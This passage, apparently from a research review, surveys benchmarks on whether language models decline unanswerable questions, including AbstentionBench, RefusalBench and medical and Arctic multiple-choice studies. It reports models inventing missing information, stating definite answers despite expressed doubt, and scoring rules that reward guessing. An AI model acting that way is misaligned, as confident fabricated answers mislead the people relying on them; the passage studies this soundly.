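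The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. Models did best on questions with no known answer, with almost perfect recall on one such set, but recall was close to zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had nearly the same average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining. Two reasoning models had, on average, 24 percent lower recall (the share of questions they should have declined that they did decline) than the models they were built from. Recall also dropped in mathematics and science, the fields that such training targets. When the researchers removed necessary information from a problem, the reasoning models often invented it. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning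 but still gave a definite final answer. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers encourages models to give definite ones. Instructions describing when to decline improved recall.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models often failed to decline unsolvable problems, even though they had internal information about whether a problem was solvable. If so, a probe could detect some unanswerable questions that the model answers.

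The *AbstentionBench* scores are somewhat uncertain because another language model judged whether each response counted as declining. That model agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time, so small differences between the tested models may not be real.

### Newer models

Most of the models in that study are now outdated. *TIAR* (2026) gives recall for two later ones on some of the same datasets.

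| Kind of question | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No known answer | 100% | 82.6% |
| Answer has changed since training | 73.2% | 19.6% |
| Mathematics with missing information | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 66.7% |

Of these four kinds, both models did best on questions with no known answer. They also did well on questions with unclear meanings, where recall was 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.1 percent for Gemini 3. Gemini 3's low score on changed facts may be partly due to outdated labels. *AbstentionBench* counted a fact as changed if it changed after the models it tested were trained, and a newer model may have learned the current answer.

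*RefusalBench* (2026) also supports the earlier finding about size. It tested more than 30 models on questions about supplied documents, which the researchers had altered to make them incomplete or unclear. Larger models were no better at declining when they should, and longer reasoning did not help, but training could improve this ability.

Multiple-choice tests can measure more directly how models respond when the correct answer is missing. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) removed the correct option from medical questions and added an option to abstain. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question itself and left the models no basis for an answer.

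Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight recent models 194 questions based on findings from Arctic research, each with and without its correct option. The models could always abstain. With the correct option present, abstention rates ranged from 0 percent for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0 percent for ChatGPT Astra. Removing the correct option raised the rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra at 11.1 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 10.8.

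ChatGPT Astra therefore abstained on about 74 percent of questions without a correct option and 63 percent of those with one. Only 54 percent of its abstentions were on questions without a correct option, compared with the 50 percent expected from abstaining at random. An abstention is thus almost no evidence that the correct option is missing.

Many of those abstentions may still have been sensible. A model that never learned an Arctic finding cannot determine whether the correct option is present, and would have to guess. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake whenever the correct option is present, even if the model never learned the answer. Their test measures whether models detect a missing answer, which requires knowledge of the subject. A model that rejects by lack of data would instead abstain on both versions of an unfamiliar question.

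Scoring rules also affect how often declining improves a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that most benchmarks reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. The net score in its own test of factual knowledge currently adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. A model with probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average by answering, so it should decline when p is below one half, which is Chow's rule with t = 0.5.

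In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* listed Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model on this test, with 79 percent of answers correct. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, followed by the much smaller LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent. A model can keep this rate low by often declining to answer, so a low rate is not evidence of broad knowledge.
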